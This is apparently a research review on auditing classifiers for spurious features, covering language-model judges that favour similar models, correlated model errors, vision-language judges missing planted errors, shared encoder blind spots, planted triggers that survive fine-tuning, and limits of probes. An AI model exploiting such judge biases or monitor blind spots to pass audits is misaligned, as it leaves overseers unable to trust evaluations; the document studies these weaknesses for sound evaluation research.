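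Two models can have a positive CAPA without sharing a shortcut, because the chance level assumes that a model is equally likely to fail on any question, and real questions vary in difficulty. If 50 of the 100 questions are so easy that both models get them right, and the models' errors on the other 50 are unrelated, CAPA would still be about 0.15.

### Do judges give higher scores to similar models?

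Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a collection of difficult questions in 14 fields. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers computed CAPA from the multiple-choice answers. Nine judges marked the free answers right or wrong without seeing the correct answer, and a model's score from a judge is the share of its answers that the judge marked right.

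Every judge gave higher scores to models more similar to itself, with an average correlation of 0.84 (0.9 in an appendix). Most of this correlation could arise without bias. The judges are fairly capable, so models that resemble them tend to be capable too and deserve higher scores. Goel and colleagues therefore calculated partial correlations between similarity and score, which remove the part of each that a model's accuracy predicts.

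The partial correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65, and all were statistically significant. Squaring them shows that 12% to 42% of the remaining variation in scores is associated with similarity. The four judges with fewer than 10 billion parameters had values of 0.60 to 0.65. Four of the five larger judges had values of 0.35 to 0.45, but Gemma 2 27B reached 0.65. The estimates are imprecise because there were only 38 or 39 models for each judge, and the lowest has a 95% confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.60.

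One of their examples shows how hard it is to separate bias from quality. Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative, Qwen2.5-7B, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although the Llama model had scored higher on the multiple-choice form, 51% to 41%. The Qwen judge may have been partly right, because the Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 chat models also did unusually well on free answers when a panel of judges was given the correct options. Controlling for multiple-choice accuracy may therefore not remove all real differences in quality. However, three of the five judges on that panel were Qwen or Gemma models. Having the correct options should have limited any favouritism, but establishing how much of the advantage was real would take a human check.

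The study also shows only that similarity correlates with higher scores. Proving that it causes them would require making a model less similar to its judge without making it worse, which Goel and colleagues call an open problem. The judges were all open models from 2024, with at most 72 billion parameters.

Most judges ranked capable models above weak ones, but they tended to pass too many wrong answers. Llama-3.1-8B was lenient with every model, while Qwen2.5-72B caught many of the wrong answers from weak models but became more lenient as the models got stronger. That increasing leniency is worrying in an audit, because the developer most needs help with errors that are hard to spot.

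### How often do models choose the same wrong answer?

Different language models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) analysed over 350 models, mostly through two public leaderboards. For every pair of models, it counted how often their answers matched on the questions both got wrong.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
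|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

The chance levels differ because HELM's questions have three wrong options each, while most of Hugging Face's have nine. On Hugging Face, models from the same company matched 6.6 percentage points more often than others, and models with the same basic architecture 7.6 points more often. These effects are small compared with the 29-point gap between observed agreement and chance, so picking a judge from another company removes only part of the problem. On HELM, a Google model and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong. Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two.

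The errors of more accurate models were more alike, even after accounting for company, architecture and size. Goel and colleagues found the same trend with CAPA when they compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, which are the ones people use as judges.

Some of this agreement may have nothing to do with how the models work. A chance level of one third assumes that the three wrong options are equally tempting, but people who write exams usually include one that looks plausible. Mistakes in the answer key could also inflate the trend. If the key is wrong, two models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and these cases make up more of the apparent errors as models make fewer real ones.

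A plausible wrong option is still a problem for an audit. If the judge and the target both choose it, for whatever reason, the judge will pass the target's wrong answer.

### Why judges overrate weak models and underrate strong ones

Kim and colleagues also tested what happens when a judge's own answers serve as the answer key. The target then gets credit whenever it agrees with the judge. It gains a point it does not deserve when both give the same wrong answer, and loses one it does deserve when it is right and the judge is wrong. So

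judged accuracy − true accuracy = P(both give the same wrong answer) − P(target right, judge wrong)

A weak target makes more errors than a strong one, so it has more chances to share an error with the judge, and it is less often right where the judge is wrong. The table illustrates this with 100 hypothetical questions, of which the judge gets 80 right.

| | Weak target | Strong target |
|---|---|---|
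| Both right | 55 | 75 |
| Only the target right | 5 | 15 |
| Only the judge right | 25 | 5 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9 | 3 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 6 | 2 |
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 78% |

The true difference between the targets is 30 points, but the judge measures 14. A perfect target would score 80%, the judge's accuracy. Results on HELM followed this pattern, and judges gave some of the largest undeserved gains to models from the same company.

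In most audits, the judge reads the target's answer without comparing it with an answer of its own. This should help strong targets, because a judge can sometimes recognise a good answer that it would not have found. The judges in Goel and colleagues' study worked this way and were mostly too lenient, so the penalty for strong models may be smaller in practice than the answer-key test suggests.

A language-model judge may share the shortcut it is supposed to detect. Suppose a bird classifier and its judge have both learned to associate seabirds with the sea. If the classifier labels a gull a waterbird because of the waves behind it, the judge may accept that explanation. If a better classifier relies on the shape of the bill, a judge that has learned little about bills may rate its explanation lower. The audit could then make the classifier with the shortcut look better.

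### Are newer judges less biased?

Language-model judges tend to favour their own answers, a bias called self-preference. It is hard to measure, partly because a judge's own answers may be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) reviews attempts to separate bias from quality, for instance by using tasks whose answers a program can verify. It also cites work that ties self-preference to perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. On this account, a judge gives higher scores to text it finds easy to predict, whether or not it recognises the writing as its own, so it would also favour the writing of similar models.

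*Who Judges Matters* cites a 2026 study by Pombal and colleagues that found judges favoured models of their own family even with rubrics, which should leave less to the judge's taste.

There is little direct evidence on whether newer judges do better. In the study by Goel and colleagues, larger judges had lower partial correlations, which is mildly encouraging. But capable models' mistakes are becoming more similar, so a better judge could be less biased towards similar models and still have more of them to judge.

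Newer judges also differ from one another. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) compares four and reports a bias related to answer length in all but one, Skywork. According to the paper, accuracy or correlation with human preferences can conceal such differences. For example, two judges could agree with people equally often, while one of them errs mainly on long answers. A developer comparing a talkative model with a terse one would need to know which judge has this bias.

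### Planted errors that vision-language judges miss

Planting errors gives a more direct test of a judge, because the experimenter knows what the judge should find. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Khan, Suryanarayanan et al., 2026) tested four VLMs this way: Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.5-397B. For each of 600 questions about images and 750 requests for new images, Gemini models produced a good output and then a version with an error, such as a labrador in place of a dalmatian, a statue that is not in the park, or a shadow that points towards the light. More than 4,000 cases remained after human annotators had checked every one.

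The annotators also set aside harmless changes, such as paraphrases. A good judge should react to the errors and ignore these changes. The table gives the range across the four judges and various prompts.

| Method | Text: errors missed | Text: harmless changes ignored | Images: errors missed | Images: harmless changes ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score one output alone | 25–48% | 26–50% | 32–56% | 40–68% |
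| Choose between two outputs | 12–23% | 12–23% | 18–36% | 11–35% |
| Score against a reference | 15–22% | 17–26% | 22–30% | 30–36% |

A judge scoring one output at a time missed an error if it gave the faulty output the same score as the good one. A judge choosing between the two missed the error unless it picked the good output in both orders. A judge given a reference missed the error if it gave the faulty output full marks. This last definition is generous, because a judge that deducted a point from every output would never miss an error.

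Khan and colleagues recommend having judges choose between two outputs, with separate criteria for different aspects of quality, because this method misses the fewest errors. That advice looks less secure when the changes are harmless, because judges choosing between two outputs seldom treat them as harmless. Scoring has a similar problem. With the simplest prompt for scoring text, Gemini's score changed in 68% of the cases with a real error and in 57% of the harmless ones. An audit that counts how often a fault occurs needs high specificity as well as high sensitivity, and these judges often seem to react to any difference. The harmless cases are a hard test, however, because they began as attempts to plant an error, so some may be borderline.

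When judges scored text on its own, they had the most trouble with errors about what is visible in the picture and errors of context or culture. For generated images, violations of physics and common sense were the hardest to catch. These weaknesses matter when auditing for spurious features, because the auditor often has to notice a small object or an odd detail behind the main subject. Letting a judge reason more did not reliably help, and sometimes made its performance worse. Judges sometimes named an error in their justification but did not lower the score, so reading the justifications recovered a few of the missed errors.

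Gemini was generally the best judge in this test, but it had also written the good text answers and the faulty versions, and a related model had made the images. It may therefore have had an advantage on familiar material. Repeating the test with outputs from another developer's models would show how much that mattered.

### What do reference answers and tools change?

A judge that is given a reference answer doesn't need to know the correct answer itself. In an experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges with a reference missed fewer errors than judges that scored an output alone, although the two definitions of a miss differ. When the researchers paraphrased the references for text, Gemini's miss rate rose from 15% to 19%, which suggests that it was partly comparing wording. For images, a different but equally correct reference helped, and Qwen's miss rate fell from 28% to 17%.

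Reference answers are less useful for finding shortcuts. A classifier that calls a gull a waterbird because of the sea behind it will still match the reference. To catch the shortcut, the developer would need someone to write a reference for the reasoning as well as the answer. For political slant, even the correct answer is unclear, and OpenAI had to define one before it could check its judge.

Tools let a judge gather evidence that was not in its prompt. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reviews judges that search the web, run code, crop images or query a database before they decide. It describes two situations in which a judge without tools cannot succeed however well it reasons. The judge may need facts it did not learn in training, such as a recently revised drug dosage, or the correct verdict may depend on something the text does not record, such as whether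 a program works when run.

You et al. also compared two kinds of judge on three standard tests, in which the judge picks the better of two answers. Five judges used tools or several cooperating agents, and three only reasoned. Most had 7 or 8 billion parameters. The table compares the best judge of each kind.

| Test | Best judge with tools or agents | Best judge that only reasons |
|---|---|---|
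| RewardBench | 89.1% | 86.0% |
| RM-Bench | 83.7% | 73.9% |
| JudgeBench | 66.7% | 67.7% |

All three figures in the first column come from TIR-Judge, a system that can run code. The other four systems scored between 45% and 52% on JudgeBench and below all three reasoning judges on RM-Bench. The comparison does not isolate the effect of tools, because the systems also differ in their underlying models and training. These tests may also understate the benefit of tools, since a fixed pair of answers often contains everything the judge needs.

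Tools could help an audit for spurious features more than these scores suggest, because a judge with access to the target can run experiments on it. For example, the judge could swap the background in the bird classifier's input and see whether the answer changes. The judge's verdict would then depend on what the classifier does, and much less on whether its explanation sounds reasonable.

Each extra step can also fail. You et al. warn that a judge may investigate the wrong claim, retrieve weak evidence or misread a tool's output, and that its verdict may still look well supported. In a background swap, the network that cuts out a gull might leave a strip of water around its feet. The classifier would still label the image "waterbird" because of the water, and the judge would wrongly report that the background made no difference.

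## Does a shared pretrained backbone give auditor and target the same blind spots?

Developers usually build an image classifier from a network that somebody else has trained on a very large dataset. They add a small classifier on top or train the whole network a little further. The pretrained part is called the backbone or, for images, the encoder. Since so many developers use the same few encoders, the auditor and the target often share one. In the experiments by Setlur and colleagues, for instance, CLIP labelled the backgrounds, and the classifier they repaired was a linear layer on CLIP's embeddings.

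The shared encoder turns an image x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features. The target computes h(φ(x)) and the auditor computes k(φ(x)), where h and k are the functions each has learned. If two images have identical features, φ(x) = φ(x′), the target must give both the same answer, and so must the auditor.

A shared blind spot can be harmless. Suppose the encoder gives a gull the same features whether it stands in a harbour or a forest. The auditor then can't tell the backgrounds apart, but swapping them can't change the target's answer either, so the target has no background shortcut for the auditor to miss. The auditor could still miss a gap in the target's accuracy between the two backgrounds, but the background would not be causing it.

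A problem arises when the encoder keeps the background but mixes it with the bird. For example, an encoder might have a single feature, z = b + s, where b is +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and s is +1 for water and −1 for land. Waterbirds on land and landbirds on water then both get z = 0. If the target and the auditor each learn, for each value of z, the answer that is most often right on the Waterbirds training images, they behave as follows.

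| Group | Images | z | Target's answer | Auditor's label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 2 | Waterbird | Water |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 0 | Landbird | Water |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 0 | Landbird (wrong) | Water (wrong) |
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | −2 | Landbird | Land |

At z = 0, the 184 landbirds on water outnumber the 56 waterbirds on land, so the target labels every bird there "landbird" and the auditor labels every background there "water". Both are 98.8% accurate overall, and both are wrong on the same 56 images. Using the auditor's labels, the developer would measure 100% accuracy for landbirds on either background and 95% for waterbirds "on water". The auditor would assign no images to the waterbirds-on-land group, where the target always fails. An auditor whose encoder represented the bird and the background separately would have found that group.

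### Pairs of images that CLIP confuses

Real encoders can give two different photographs nearly the same features, though rarely exactly the same. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), the best-known study of the problem, searched two large image collections for such pairs. It used a second encoder, DINOv2, which learns from images without text, to check that the pictures really differed. It kept pairs whose cosine similarity was above 0.95 under CLIP and below 0.6 under DINOv2, and called them CLIP-blind pairs.

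The researchers then wrote simple questions about the differences, such as which way a dog is facing. A model got credit for each of the 150 pairs only if it answered correctly for both images, so guessing would score 25%. People answered 95.7% of the individual questions correctly. LLaVA-1.5, a language model that receives images through CLIP's encoder, got 24.7% of the pairs right, and GPT-4V got 38.7%.

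The study sorted the questions into nine visual patterns, such as counting and orientation, and compared each model's scores on them with CLIP's. The correlation was 0.87 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.71 for InstructBLIP, both of which use CLIP's encoder. The models may inherit the encoder's weaknesses, but this is weak evidence because, with only nine points, a correlation of 0.71 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.1 to 0.9. Google's Bard and Gemini, whose encoders were not public, had correlations of 0.79 and 0.72, so some patterns may be hard for most models. GPT-4V's correlation was only 0.31.

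Changing the encoder is a better test. Interleaving DINOv2's features with CLIP's raised the original LLaVA's score from 5.5% to 16.7%. More than doubling the number of CLIP features by using larger images had raised it only to 6.0%, so the amount of input does not explain the gain. But the pairs had been chosen so that DINOv2 could tell them apart, which gave it an advantage. In LLaVA-1.5, DINOv2 raised the score by 3.3 points, or about five of the 150 pairs. MAE, an encoder that played no part in choosing the pairs, raised it by 2.6 points, or about four pairs.

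Results from 2025 and 2026 on a companion test for CLIP-type encoders support the same conclusion and have the same weakness. *Kernel-based Unsupervised Embedding Alignment for Enhanced Visual Representation in Vision-language Models* (2025) trained three CLIP encoders to match DINOv2's measure of similarity between images, and their scores rose by 2 to 3 points. *un²CLIP* (2025) also reports gains from fine-tuning CLIP to capture more visual detail. However, the test has only 135 pairs, so a gain of 3 points is about four more correct pairs. *Rethinking Contrastive Loss in CLIP Post-training* (2026) points out this small size and warns against interpreting the patterns one by one, since each has only 15 pairs.

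CLIP-type encoders also differ from one another. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, their scores on the companion test ranged from 19.3%, for an original CLIP model, to 39.3%. Part of that spread must arise because the pairs were chosen to confuse an original CLIP model. But small design choices matter on other tests too. Sarridis and colleagues found that cutting images into patches 32 pixels wide instead of 16 lowered worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars by 6.8 points when the rest of the design stayed the same. So a developer who wants to know whether two networks share a backbone needs to know the exact version each one uses.

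### One encoder, two ways of reading it

A cosine similarity of 0.95 still leaves an angle of about 18 degrees between two embeddings, and another network may be able to use the difference. CLIP compares text with a single vector that summarizes the whole image, but its image encoder also produces a vector for each patch of the image. LLaVA-1.5 takes these patch vectors, 576 per image, as input.

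Li, Koh and Du (2024), in *Exploring How Generative MLLMs Perceive More Than CLIP*, measured how much this matters by asking each model to match captions with photographs that differ only in whether one object is to the left or right of another.

| Model | Single images right | Both images of a pair right |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 49.0% | 1.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, same frozen encoder | 96.6% | 93.2% |
| LLaVA-1.5, retrained by Li and colleagues | 84.5% | 68.9% |
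| The same, retrained on the summary alone | 44.2% | 8.7% |
| Random guessing | 50.0% | 25.0% |

A model that received identical features for both images would always choose the same caption, so it would get half the images right and none of the pairs. CLIP's results are very close to this. Yet its encoder's features did contain information about which object was on the left, because LLaVA-1.5 could extract it using the same encoder unchanged.

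If the target reads the patches, it can learn a shortcut based on position, such as a hospital's token always being on the left of a scan. CLIP could not reliably label that attribute, even though it runs on the same encoder. It is much safer for the target to use only the summary and the auditor to read the patches, because the auditor then has at least as much information as the target.

Access to the patches may not be enough, though. When Li and colleagues gave CLIP's matching procedure the patches and their positions, it got only 22.3% of the left-right pairs right, which is below chance. They also turned LLaVA-1.5 into a model that matches embeddings as CLIP does. It got 95.1% of the pairs right when it received the question along with the image, and none when it received the image alone. An auditor that computes one fixed embedding per image, before anyone has named the attribute,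 may therefore lose details it could have kept.

Li and colleagues argue that *Eyes Wide Shut?* blamed the encoder for losses that come from using its output badly. They are partly right, since on the blind pairs LLaVA-1.5 scored 36.0% under their scoring method and CLIP 14.0%. But people score far higher, so either the encoder does lose some information or LLaVA-1.5 also uses its output poorly.

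A much larger experiment suggests that the encoder strongly influences what a model can do. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models*, combined 70 encoders with three language models and trained all 210 combinations, leaving the encoders frozen. Before training, they scored each encoder by whether images it represented as similar had captions that the language model also represented as similar. These scores correlated with the trained models' average performance at 0.82 to 0.90. But two models with the same average performance can still fail on different images.

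The summary embedding has particular trouble with crowded pictures. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) measured the similarity between photographs and the names of the objects in them, and found that it fell as the number of objects grew. Beyond six to eight objects, the names were about as similar to images of random noise as to the photographs. This drop would be expected if the embedding simply added up one direction for each object. If the directions were orthogonal and equally long, the cosine with each of k objects would be 1/√k, or 0.5 for four objects and 0.35 for eight. An auditor that relies on the summary embedding may therefore get very little information about a small ship behind a gull on a busy quay.

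Other failures arise after the encoder. *VLMs have Tunnel Vision* (2025) cites research that traces some errors about basic shapes to the language model, even where the encoder's features were adequate. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) reports that many models keep the same answer about a visual illusion after an edit to the picture changes the correct answer. Its listed causes include mixed-up visual features and expectations learned from text. Two models could share those expectations without sharing an encoder, much as language models from different companies often choose the same wrong answer.

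Recent models still make visual mistakes. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 66% to 84% on three groups of tasks in *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), and GPT-5 scores 42% to 71%, but these scores don't show how much the encoder and the language model each contribute to the errors.

### Does a different encoder fail on different inputs?

The most useful comparison comes from text-to-image models, where the shared part is the network that encodes the prompt. In *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023) built MultiMon, a system that looks for "erroneous agreement", where two prompts mean different things but lead to the same output, so at least one output must be wrong. MultiMon finds such prompts without generating pictures, by searching for pairs of sentences that have similar CLIP embeddings but that a separate text model places far apart.

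GPT-4 then describes what the sentences have in common and writes new pairs of the same kind. It found 14 types of failure, including negation and quantifiers such as "a few" and "many". Tong and colleagues tested 100 of the new pairs on four image generators. Two of the researchers judged the pictures without knowing where each pair came from, and counted a pair as a failure if at least one of its pictures was wrong. The failure rate was 80%, compared with 20% for pairs that MultiMon produced from randomly chosen sentences. The comparison with random sentences makes this convincing evidence that weaknesses in CLIP predict failures in models that depend on it.

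A CLIP auditor would struggle to detect these failures. Suppose a generator uses CLIP to encode "a shelf with a few books" and draws a full shelf. The auditor compares the picture with that phrase and with "a shelf with many books", but CLIP gives the two phrases almost the same embedding, so the auditor has little basis for choosing between them. MultiMon avoids the problem only because it uses a separate text model that can distinguish the phrases.

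An auditor with a different encoder from the target's may still share its blind spots. Tong and colleagues took 27 prompts from the figures in the first version of their paper and tried them on two generators with different text encoders. About 71% failed on DeepFloyd, which uses the T5 encoder, and about 69% failed on DALL-E 3, which uses a proprietary one. Tong and colleagues suggest that the encoders' training data may have similar gaps.

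Those figures can't be compared directly with the 80%, which counts pairs instead of single prompts. The 27 prompts were also published because they were striking examples, and there is no failure rate for ordinary prompts on the same two generators. Still, the figures make it doubtful that changing the encoder would remove most shared failures. It would remove some, because the search also found weaknesses specific to T5, such as ambiguous pronouns.

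### Biases that survive fine-tuning

A target can also inherit a shortcut from its backbone that its own training data would never have taught it. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain this with a linear classifier. Its weights w come from a large first dataset, and a developer then trains it further on a small one. For an image x with label y, each training step changes w by a multiple of

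(σ(w · x) − y) x

where σ turns the classifier's score into a probability. Every change is therefore a multiple of some image in the small dataset. If a direction v is at right angles to all of those images, w · v never changes, and the classifier remains exactly as sensitive to v as it was before.

To test this on real networks, Salman and colleagues added a yellow square to some of the dog pictures in ImageNet, trained networks on them, and adapted the networks to other tasks whose images had no squares. Adding the square to test images still made the adapted networks misclassify pictures they had classified correctly. Retraining every layer instead of only the last weakened this effect. Adding squares at random to the new training images eliminated it, but only when the researchers retrained every layer.

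Natural biases transferred too. Networks trained on ordinary ImageNet pictures associate a yellow disc with tennis balls. After further training on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures with no tennis-ball class, they still reacted to the disc, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 did not.

An audit that uses images from the new task will find nothing wrong, because those images have no yellow squares to group by. The bias is also hardest to remove when the backbone stays frozen, and in that case an auditor built on the same backbone has exactly the same features as the target.

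Later work is more reassuring about targets that developers retrain in full. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) took a network trained to classify gender and retrained all of it to recognise 11 other attributes of faces, using 1,024 images for each. They measured bias as the difference in false positive rate between women and men. For seven attributes, the retrained network was no more biased than when they started from networks trained to recognise hats, fringes or chubbiness. For the other four, which were earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes, starting from the gender classifier increased the bias.

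The difference disappeared with about 512 images for earrings and 4,096 for bags under the eyes. Changing the mix of men and women in the new training data also helped. Wang and Russakovsky attribute the more pessimistic findings of Salman and colleagues to frozen layers, and the yellow-square results support this explanation. Pretraining can even reduce a bias slightly. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) found that fine-tuned models relied a little less on where objects appear in the picture than models trained from scratch did.

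But retraining every layer can let the target use features that the auditor can't detect. It changes the target's encoder from φ to φ′, and two images that were identical under φ may differ under φ′. Suppose the original encoder ignores the metal token on an X-ray. A target with a frozen backbone could not use the token, but a retrained one can learn to detect it while the auditor's frozen copy still ignores it. Starting from the same backbone therefore doesn't guarantee that both networks detect the same things. Training a probe on φ′ would avoid this problem, provided somebody has labelled the tokens.

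### What sharing makes easier

The main argument for a shared backbone is that it lets the developer interpret the target's features in words. If the target is a linear layer on CLIP's image embeddings, its score for "waterbird" is w · φ(x). The developer can take t, CLIP's embedding of "water" scaled to length 1, and compute w · t. Moving an image's features a distance δ along t changes the score by δ(w · t), so if w · t is large, the target may rely on water. Checking another word takes almost no work. LADDER had to fit a map between the target's features and CLIP's before it could run a similar check, and that map can be wrong.

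The same mixing that misleads both networks can make this reading wrong. If CLIP places "water" close to "waterbird", a target that recognises waterbirds correctly will seem to depend on water. The method also applies only to the summary embedding, because CLIP does not train the patch embeddings to match text. It becomes unreliable once the developer retrains the backbone. It seems best suited to suggesting attributes, which the developer can then test by swapping the background in real images.

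None of these studies directly compares an auditor that shares the target's backbone with one that does not. Researchers could do this fairly simply on Waterbirds by training one target and two auditors, one on the target's encoder and one on another. They would match the auditors' accuracy in labelling backgrounds within each class of bird, then compare each auditor's measured gap with the true one. If sharing an encoder matters, the auditor that shares the target's should make a larger share of its errors on images the target gets wrong, and its measured gap should be further from the truth. Repeating the test with a retrained target would show whether the effect grows or shrinks as the two encoders become less alike.

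## Why does finding nothing not show that a spurious feature is absent?

If a developer audits the bird classifier for reliance on the background and finds nothing, the classifier may have no shortcut, or the auditor may have missed one. It can also be unclear what the developer failed to find, because people take a null result like this to support three different claims.

The claim that a spurious feature such as the background is absent can mean three things. It can mean that the background is not encoded, so the target's internal representation of an image, φ(x), carries no information about whether the scene is water or land. It can mean only that the background is not used, so changing it would not change the target's decision, though φ(x) may still carry the information. Or it can mean that the target does not use the background on any relevant input, including kinds of picture missing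 from the audit.

Evidence for one of these claims may be only weak evidence for the others. As with the shared encoders, if changing the background leaves φ(x) exactly the same, it cannot change the decision. But a classifier can represent a forest in detail and give it no weight. And a classifier that ignores the background in clear photographs might rely on it in fog, when the bird is hard to see. The networks that Salman and colleagues trained on images of dogs with yellow squares looked fine on images from their new tasks until the researchers added a square.

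*LEACE* (2023), a paper about erasing information from representations, shows that a model can encode a feature most clearly in one layer and rely on it most in another. The researchers erased parts of speech, such as "noun" and "verb", from one layer of BERT at a time and measured how well it still filled in missing words. Erasing them made only a mild difference until layer 8 and did the most damage at layer 11, yet probes predict parts of speech best from earlier layers. A developer who judged reliance by probe accuracy would therefore have checked the wrong layers.

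### What a probe's accuracy can show

To train a probe, the developer runs images with known backgrounds through the target, keeps the target's weights fixed and records φ(x) for each image. A small classifier then learns to predict the background from these numbers. The usual choice is logistic regression, which computes

P(water) = σ(w · φ(x) + b)

where σ turns a score into a probability. Training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until the predictions fit the labels as well as they can. The developer then measures the probe's accuracy on images left out of training. If half of them show water, guessing gives 50%.

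Suppose someone could build the best possible classifier, one that always picks the likelier background for a given φ(x). Its accuracy would be ½ + ½D, where D measures how much the representations of water images differ from those of land images. D is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all. No trained probe can beat this classifier, so

D ≥ 2 × (probe accuracy) − 1

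Leaving aside sampling error, a probe with 80% accuracy shows that D is at least 0.6, but one with 50% accuracy shows only that D is at least 0, which is true of any two distributions. High accuracy is therefore evidence that the representation carries information about the background, but chance accuracy sets no upper limit on how much it carries.

A probe also gives only a lower limit when information is measured in bits. With equal numbers of water and land images, the background carries 1 bit of information, and φ(x) reveals at least 1 minus the probe's average loss in bits about it. The developer doesn't know how much higher the true amount is, because that depends on how much lower the best possible probe's average loss would be.

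A probe can fail to detect the background because it was trained on too few images or because it is the wrong kind of classifier. Suppose a feature is 0 in every land image and either +1 or −1, equally often, in water images. Its average is 0 for both backgrounds, so logistic regression gives it no weight. But the feature's square is always 0 for land and 1 for water, which identifies the background every time.

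### A fresh classifier finds what the adversary missed

Researchers have known for years that a checker's result can mislead when it scores no better than chance. In *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, Elazar and Goldberg (2018) trained networks on simple tasks, such as predicting whether a tweet came with a positive or a negative emoji. With each network they trained an adversary, a second network trained to predict an attribute of the tweet's author, such as race, from the first network's representation. They trained the first network to do its own task well while making the adversary fail. They balanced the tweets across both the task and the attribute, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

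In one run, the adversary's accuracy at predicting race fell to 49.0%, which suggested that the representation no longer contained the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg then trained a new classifier on the finished representation, using the same architecture and the same tweets, and it reached 56.0%. Across four combinations of task and attribute, the new classifiers scored between 56.0% and 63.1%, while the adversaries stayed around 50%.

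A likely reason is that the network had learned to defeat one particular adversary, which had to keep adjusting as the representation changed, while the new classifier could train on a fixed representation. Adversarial training did remove some information about race, since a classifier could predict race with 64.5% accuracy when the network had trained without an adversary. The race labels were estimates based on where people tweeted from and the words they used, so the classifiers may have detected dialect more than race.

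The experiment undermines the claim that the networks did not encode race, but it does not show that they used race to predict emojis. Race and sentiment were unrelated in the training data, so using race would have done little to improve the predictions.

### A probe can also find what is not there

Probes can make the opposite error, detecting an attribute that the representation doesn't contain, when the attribute is correlated with the label. If a representation contained the kind of bird but nothing about the background, a probe could still label 95% of the backgrounds in the Waterbirds training images correctly, just as the auditor that looked only at the bird did.

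In *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) observed this problem when they used an adversary to remove negation from the representations of a network trained on MNLI. Probe accuracy fell only to the level of the correlation between negation and the label "contradicts". They point out that this would happen even if every trace of negation were gone, because features that identify a contradiction also help to predict negation. But a representation that still contains negation could produce the same accuracy.

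They also prove that a probe for the background may use other features even when one feature identifies the background perfectly. Suppose that in the images that are hardest to classify, this background feature is +1 for water and −1 for land, and a separate bird feature has the same value. In the other images, where bird and background disagree, the background feature is stronger, at +3 or −3. A linear probe that uses only the background feature gets every image right, and the closest image lies at distance 1 from its decision boundary. A probe that gives both features equal weight also gets every image right, but its closest image is √2, or about 1.41, away. Common training methods tend towards the boundary that is farthest from its closest image, so they favour the probe that also uses the bird feature.

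This is a problem for a popular test of whether a target uses an attribute, in which the researcher erases the attribute from the representation and checks whether the target gets worse. The erasure method trains a linear probe for the attribute, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats. To check whether this test is reliable, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers on examples that all had the same value of the attribute, so the classifiers could not learn it as a shortcut. Erasing the attribute should have made no difference to them.

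On MNLI, this eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever negation was correlated with the label. The test would therefore have falsely indicated that the classifier relied on negation. Stopping early did not help. In an artificial task where sentence length matched the label 80% of the time, a classifier that had not used length became sensitive to it partway through the erasure. By the time its accuracy started to drop, a change in length shifted its predicted probabilities by about 25 percentage points.

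The BERT experiment is less open to this objection, because its erasure method removed only 17 dimensions from the representation, compared with 360 for the repeated method. But parts of speech are correlated with many other features of a sentence, and erasing them may have removed some information about those features too. The drop at layer 11 is good evidence that BERT relies on something close to parts of speech there, though it may rely on them less than the size of the drop suggests.

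### Explanations when nobody knows what to look for

Many audits don't use a probe. Instead, the developer looks at explanations of the target's decisions, hoping that anything odd will stand out. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested this approach in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They planted artefacts in the training images of one class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as relying on an artefact if adding it to images from other classes made the model assign more than 85% of them to the class that had it in training, and as normal if this figure was below 10% for every artefact.

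They tried three kinds of explanation. Heatmaps mark the pixels that most influenced a decision. TCAV, the method that gave colour too much importance in the experiment with red and green bars, scores the importance of concepts that the user names. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced a decision.

Heatmaps highlighted the tag when Adebayo and colleagues tested an image that contained it, but they also tended to highlight it for models that ignored it, so a user would have learned very little from seeing it highlighted. The researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, using a similarity score that is close to 0 for unrelated images and 1 for identical ones. On dog photographs, the average scores of the four heatmap methods ranged from 0.71 to 0.88 for models that relied on the tag and from 0.73 to 0.81 for normal models.

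TCAV did better with the tag and the stripes if the user thought to test for them. When the researchers tested only medically sensible concepts, TCAV gave similar results for normal and flawed models. It had trouble with the blur even when they tested for it directly.

Two hundred people then rated how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers told only one of the two groups about possible spurious signals. The table gives the median ratings.

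| Explanation | Normal model, not told | Flawed model, not told | Normal model, told | Flawed model, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

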